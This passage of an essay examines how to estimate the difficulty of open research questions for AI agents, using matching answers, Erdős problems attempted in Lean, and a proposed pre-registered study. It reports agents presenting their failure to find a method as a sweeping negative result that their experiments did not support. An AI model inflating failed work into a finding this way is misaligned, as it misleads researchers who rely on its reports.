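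Still, adding answer options may reduce matching less than one would hope. Most questions in the Hugging Face collection had ten options, while those in HELM had four. Models choosing at random would match less than half as often on the Hugging Face questions, but the measured rate fell only from 60% in HELM to 42%. The comparison is loose because the collections contain different models and questions, but it is consistent with wrong answers concentrating on a few options.

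In a long calculation, slips such as a dropped sign or a lost factor are the errors most likely to differ between attempts, because there are many places to make them. Errors are most likely to match when they come from a standard approximation that doesn't apply or a textbook convention that everyone misreads. Three matching values for the laboratory's correction term are therefore good evidence against a slip but much weaker evidence against a shared misconception.

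The wording of the question also affects s. If the laboratory asks only whether the correction is positive or negative, there is one wrong answer, so any two wrong derivations match and s is 1. If it asks for the full expression, two derivations with unrelated errors will rarely agree. Also asking for intermediate results would expose some cases where different errors lead to the same final value, but two agents that start from the same invalid approximation may still match at every step.

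## Whether the difficulty of an open research question can be known

A laboratory that knew the difficulty θ of its question could take a vote among its agents if θ were 0.2, or spend the money on a different kind of check if θ were 0.8. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that engineers could find θ for a new piece of software, because doing so would require many independently developed programs.

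AI agents remove that obstacle, since a laboratory can use them to start a hundred derivations in an afternoon. But an open question has no known answer to check those derivations against.

### What a hundred unmarked answers reveal

Suppose 100 derivations of the correction term give one value 40 times, a second value 35 times and a third 25 times. At most one of these values is right, so at least 60 of the derivations failed, even if the most common value is the right one. In general, if the largest group of matching answers makes up a share m of the derivations, θ is at least about 1 − m.

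The bound is approximate because 100 derivations are only a sample. But if agents reached the right value half the time, only about 3% of such samples would contain it 40 times or fewer. The laboratory can therefore be fairly sure that θ is above 1/2 and that most derivations in a large group would be wrong.

The counts also narrow θ down to a short list of possible values.

| Sizes of the matching groups in 100 derivations | Possible values of θ, approximately |
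|---|---|
| 40, 35 and 25 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 or 1 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.10, 0.90 or 1 |
| 100 | 0 or 1 |

Every answer could be wrong, so the list of possible difficulties always includes 1, and the counts can't give a lower upper bound. When all 100 answers match, either nearly every derivation succeeds or nearly every one fails. Running a thousand derivations would make each value on the list more precise, but it wouldn't help the laboratory choose between them.

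A laboratory that can run only two derivations per question can still put a lower bound on the average difficulty of its questions. Whenever two derivations disagree, at least one has failed, so the average difficulty is at least half the rate of disagreement. If pairs disagree on 30% of questions, the average θ is at least 0.15.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning for tests with a fixed list of possible answers. It works out which scores are possible given how often the test-takers agreed and disagreed. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) states that, without the answer key, this approach can check whether an evaluation is logically consistent but not whether it is true.

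The 1 − m bound also assumes that the question has one right answer. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave each of 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading data for an American stock fund and six hypotheses about the market to test. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both measures are defensible, so the bound would imply many failures where there may be none. A laboratory needs to define its question precisely before it counts answers.

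Agreement can also reflect a model's habits. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents measured volume in shares, but 34 of 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models did. A laboratory that used only Codex would have seen near-unanimity on a choice that divided the Claude agents. All 150 Claude agents estimated trends by the same basic method, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this.

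When Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates shrank by 80–99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, largely because these agents imitated the reports. A laboratory should therefore count matching answers before its agents see each other's work.

### Open problems that a machine can mark

In mathematics, researchers can measure θ on some open questions because a proof assistant can check whether an attempt succeeded. In the main test on Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open Erdős problems, each of five models had one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

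One attempt per problem gives an average difficulty but little information about any particular problem. Adamczewski and Bloom also report repeated attempts by Astra, with varying budgets and set-ups. The last column below gives the values of θ consistent with each result at the 95% level, if we treat the attempts on a problem as equivalent.

| Problem | Attempts that failed | Estimated θ | Range for θ |
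|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 to 0.46 |
| 126 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 548 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 571 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| A problem with three failures | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.29 to 1 |

Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them, which suggests an average success rate below about 2%. But it tried each problem only two to five times, so it might still have a fair chance on some of them. Even with a perfect marker, finding out whether θ is above or below 1/2 on one question can take dozens of attempts.

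Difficulty also depends on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1 twice, at costs of $405 and $1,384, so neither attempt would have succeeded with a limit of $300. Requiring a formal proof adds further difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Some of the failed attempts may therefore have found a correct argument but failed to formalise it.

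### Finding no answer and giving a wrong one

In the main test, Astra's other 66 attempts all reached the spending limit without a verified proof. The difficulty function counts these failures the same as confident wrong answers, although they only cost money, whereas a confident wrong answer can mislead a laboratory that relies on agreement.

Suppose that two questions each have a difficulty of 0.9. On the first, nine derivations in ten are abandoned, while on the second, nine in ten return the same wrong value. From 20 derivations, the laboratory can expect two answers to the first question, both right, and 20 answers to the second, of which 18 are the same wrong value and two are right. With abandoned derivations included in the total, the 1 − m bound is 0.9 for the first question but only 0.1 for the second, so it is less informative on the question where the laboratory is more likely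 to accept a wrong answer.

Outside formal mathematics, agents may present a failure to find an answer as a finding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents completed the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same failures when they tried one of the questions again with GPT-5.6 Sol.

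That question was how to detect when the data given to a particular kind of model had shifted. The Opus agent argued, after its early attempts failed, that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the generalisation from a few failed signals "a huge leap". GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative finding, and Kirgis and colleagues judged both agents' experiments too weak. A laboratory that counted these results as two derivations might have taken their agreement as evidence that the problem has no solution.

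The agents had to produce a paper, which Kirgis and colleagues think may have encouraged the negative result. A laboratory can reduce this risk by allowing "no answer" as a response and counting it separately. An automated reviewer is a less certain remedy. The agents' own review tool rejected every draft, but both final papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether it distinguished good papers from bad ones or rejected everything.

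### Borrowing a difficulty from solved questions

A laboratory that can't check answers to its own question could measure θ on similar questions with known answers. The main problem is that researchers tend to solve the easier questions first, so the solved ones may not be representative of those that remain.

Suppose that half of the questions in a field have a difficulty of 0.2 for agents and half have a difficulty of 0.8, and that people have solved 80% of the easier questions and 20% of the harder ones. These assumptions give the following results.

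| | Solved questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share with θ = 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| One derivation fails | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Majority of three fails | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Tests on the solved questions would show that voting helps, even though it does harm on the open ones. This difference between solved and open questions would be smaller if agents and people found different questions hard. It could be larger if a model learned the answers to solved questions in training.

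Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that avoids the training problem. Its contributors supply questions from their own research that they have already answered with short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten of these problems, and seven problems received at least one passing grade. The success rate on the open Erdős problems was far lower. First Proof accepts ordinary written proofs, and Bloom picked the Erdős problems partly for their difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing solved questions. It does show that a laboratory could be badly wrong if it applied the success rate from one set of research problems to another.

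### Questions answered after the training data ends

Another option is to test a model on questions that somebody answered after its training cutoff. The model can't have memorised those answers, though it could still find them if it has web access. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026, all after the latest published training cutoff among the tested models.

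These 17 problems would still make a poor test of Astra, since five of them are included only because Astra solved them in repeated attempts. It would score 29% on the 17, compared with 7% on all 68 problems, but zero on the 12 it didn't solve. A fair test needs questions that somebody other than the tested model has answered.

The choice of questions can mislead even when other people supply the answers. If a question was answered recently, the methods it needed had probably just become available. A laboratory's own question may have been open for decades because the methods it needs don't exist.

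An estimate can also go out of date quickly. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a laboratory still using the 2025 figure would greatly overestimate how hard those problems are.

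The difficulty of the questions a laboratory asks may fall much more slowly, because researchers move on to other questions once they have an answer. A mathematician choosing from the Erdős set in November 2026 would choose from the 51 of the original 68 problems that were still open.

### Asking experts how hard a question is

Experts can rate a question's difficulty before anyone has answered it, but they usually judge how hard it would be for people. Bloom chose the Erdős problems partly because they seemed difficult, though he warned that some might have surprisingly simple solutions. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47, but failed on dozens of others.

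An unsolved question may also be easy but neglected. When it launched an earlier set of open problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* noted that previous AI solutions to Erdős problems were hard to interpret, partly because it was unclear how much effort people had already put into those problems.

Experts on AI do not necessarily predict agents' performance well either. Before their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors, who knew how the agents would work but not which questions they would receive. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Neither paper did, which is compatible with that estimate. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, which didn't happen. The coauthors could foresee that the agents might fail, but not which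 parts of the work would be hard.

Consulting more experts helps less if they share assumptions. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts judged comparisons that a score had also been used to decide. In 44 of the 45 possible pairs, the two experts disagreed less often than they would have if their departures from the score were independent. The study attributes this to a shared criterion, but it also tests an explanation like Eckhardt and Lee's, that some comparisons are harder for everyone. Simulations with varying difficulty and no shared criterion produced a count of 44 in 4–9% of cases, so the study used the size of the effect to tell the two explanations apart. Ten experts who all call a research question easy could likewise be relying on the same mistaken rule of thumb.

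A difficulty rating also leaves out how often wrong derivations will match, so it can't distinguish a misleading question from a bewildering one.

### A study that would measure difficulty at the frontier

Researchers could test all of these substitutes by having agents answer questions shortly before the true answers become available. The questions could be about the result of a scheduled measurement, a long calculation that another group is finishing, or the main finding of an unpublished paper. The true answers have to come from a source other than the agents being tested, or an error the agents share could end up in the answer key.

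The researchers would first publish the full list of questions and commit to reporting every result. Otherwise they might announce the successes and leave out the failures. When Astra solved ten major problems, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried others without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many. eWeek calls for a set of open problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted.

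Several models would then try to derive each answer many times in separate sessions, with a fixed budget, no access to new publications and permission to return no answer. The researchers would keep complete records so that others could check the counts. This is not yet standard practice. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that only 38% of the 24 research systems it examined released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

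Before the answers arrived, the researchers would record three estimates of θ for each question, based on solved questions, recently answered questions and experts' ratings. They would also predict whether the most common answer was right. To prove that nobody changed these predictions later, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short code that would come out different if anyone edited the file.

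*HERA* (2026), an assessment of an AI agent that measures quantum devices, also sealed two predictions before sending the agent's claims to a second expert for grading. One was that the two experts would agree exactly on at least 70% of items. They agreed on 64.8% and disagreed on 51 of the 145 items. A study of difficulty should therefore favor questions whose answer is a definite value or formula, and at least two people should grade anything that requires judgement.

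Once the answers were known, graders would mark each derivation right, wrong or unanswered without knowing which model had produced it. The results would show how θ varies between questions, how often wrong answers match, and which substitute came closest. They would also show how often the most common answer was wrong when, say, 90% of derivations agreed on it, which is what a laboratory most needs to know when its derivations agree.

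The number of derivations needed per question depends on what the researchers want to measure. A hundred would usually give θ to within about 10 percentage points and show which questions have θ above 1/2. Two or three per question would be enough to measure how often two derivations fail together or how often three unanimous ones are wrong, and the researchers could then cover more questions with the same total number of derivations.

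Researchers would need many questions to show that unanimous derivations are rarely wrong. If they were right on all of 50 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The laboratory would get an error rate of one in 730 by assuming independent failures, and supporting that figure would take about 2,200 unanimous answers without an error. At $300 per derivation, three derivations of each of 2,200 questions would cost about $2 million. Finding enough questions would probably be harder than paying for the derivations. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each required days of grading by experts on its exact question.

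Questions that are about to be answered may still be easier than other open questions. The researchers could check for this bias by keeping questions on the list even when their answers are late, and comparing θ for those answered after six months, two years and five years. If θ rose with the delay, a laboratory whose question was unlikely to be answered soon would have reason to expect its difficulty to be above the study's average.
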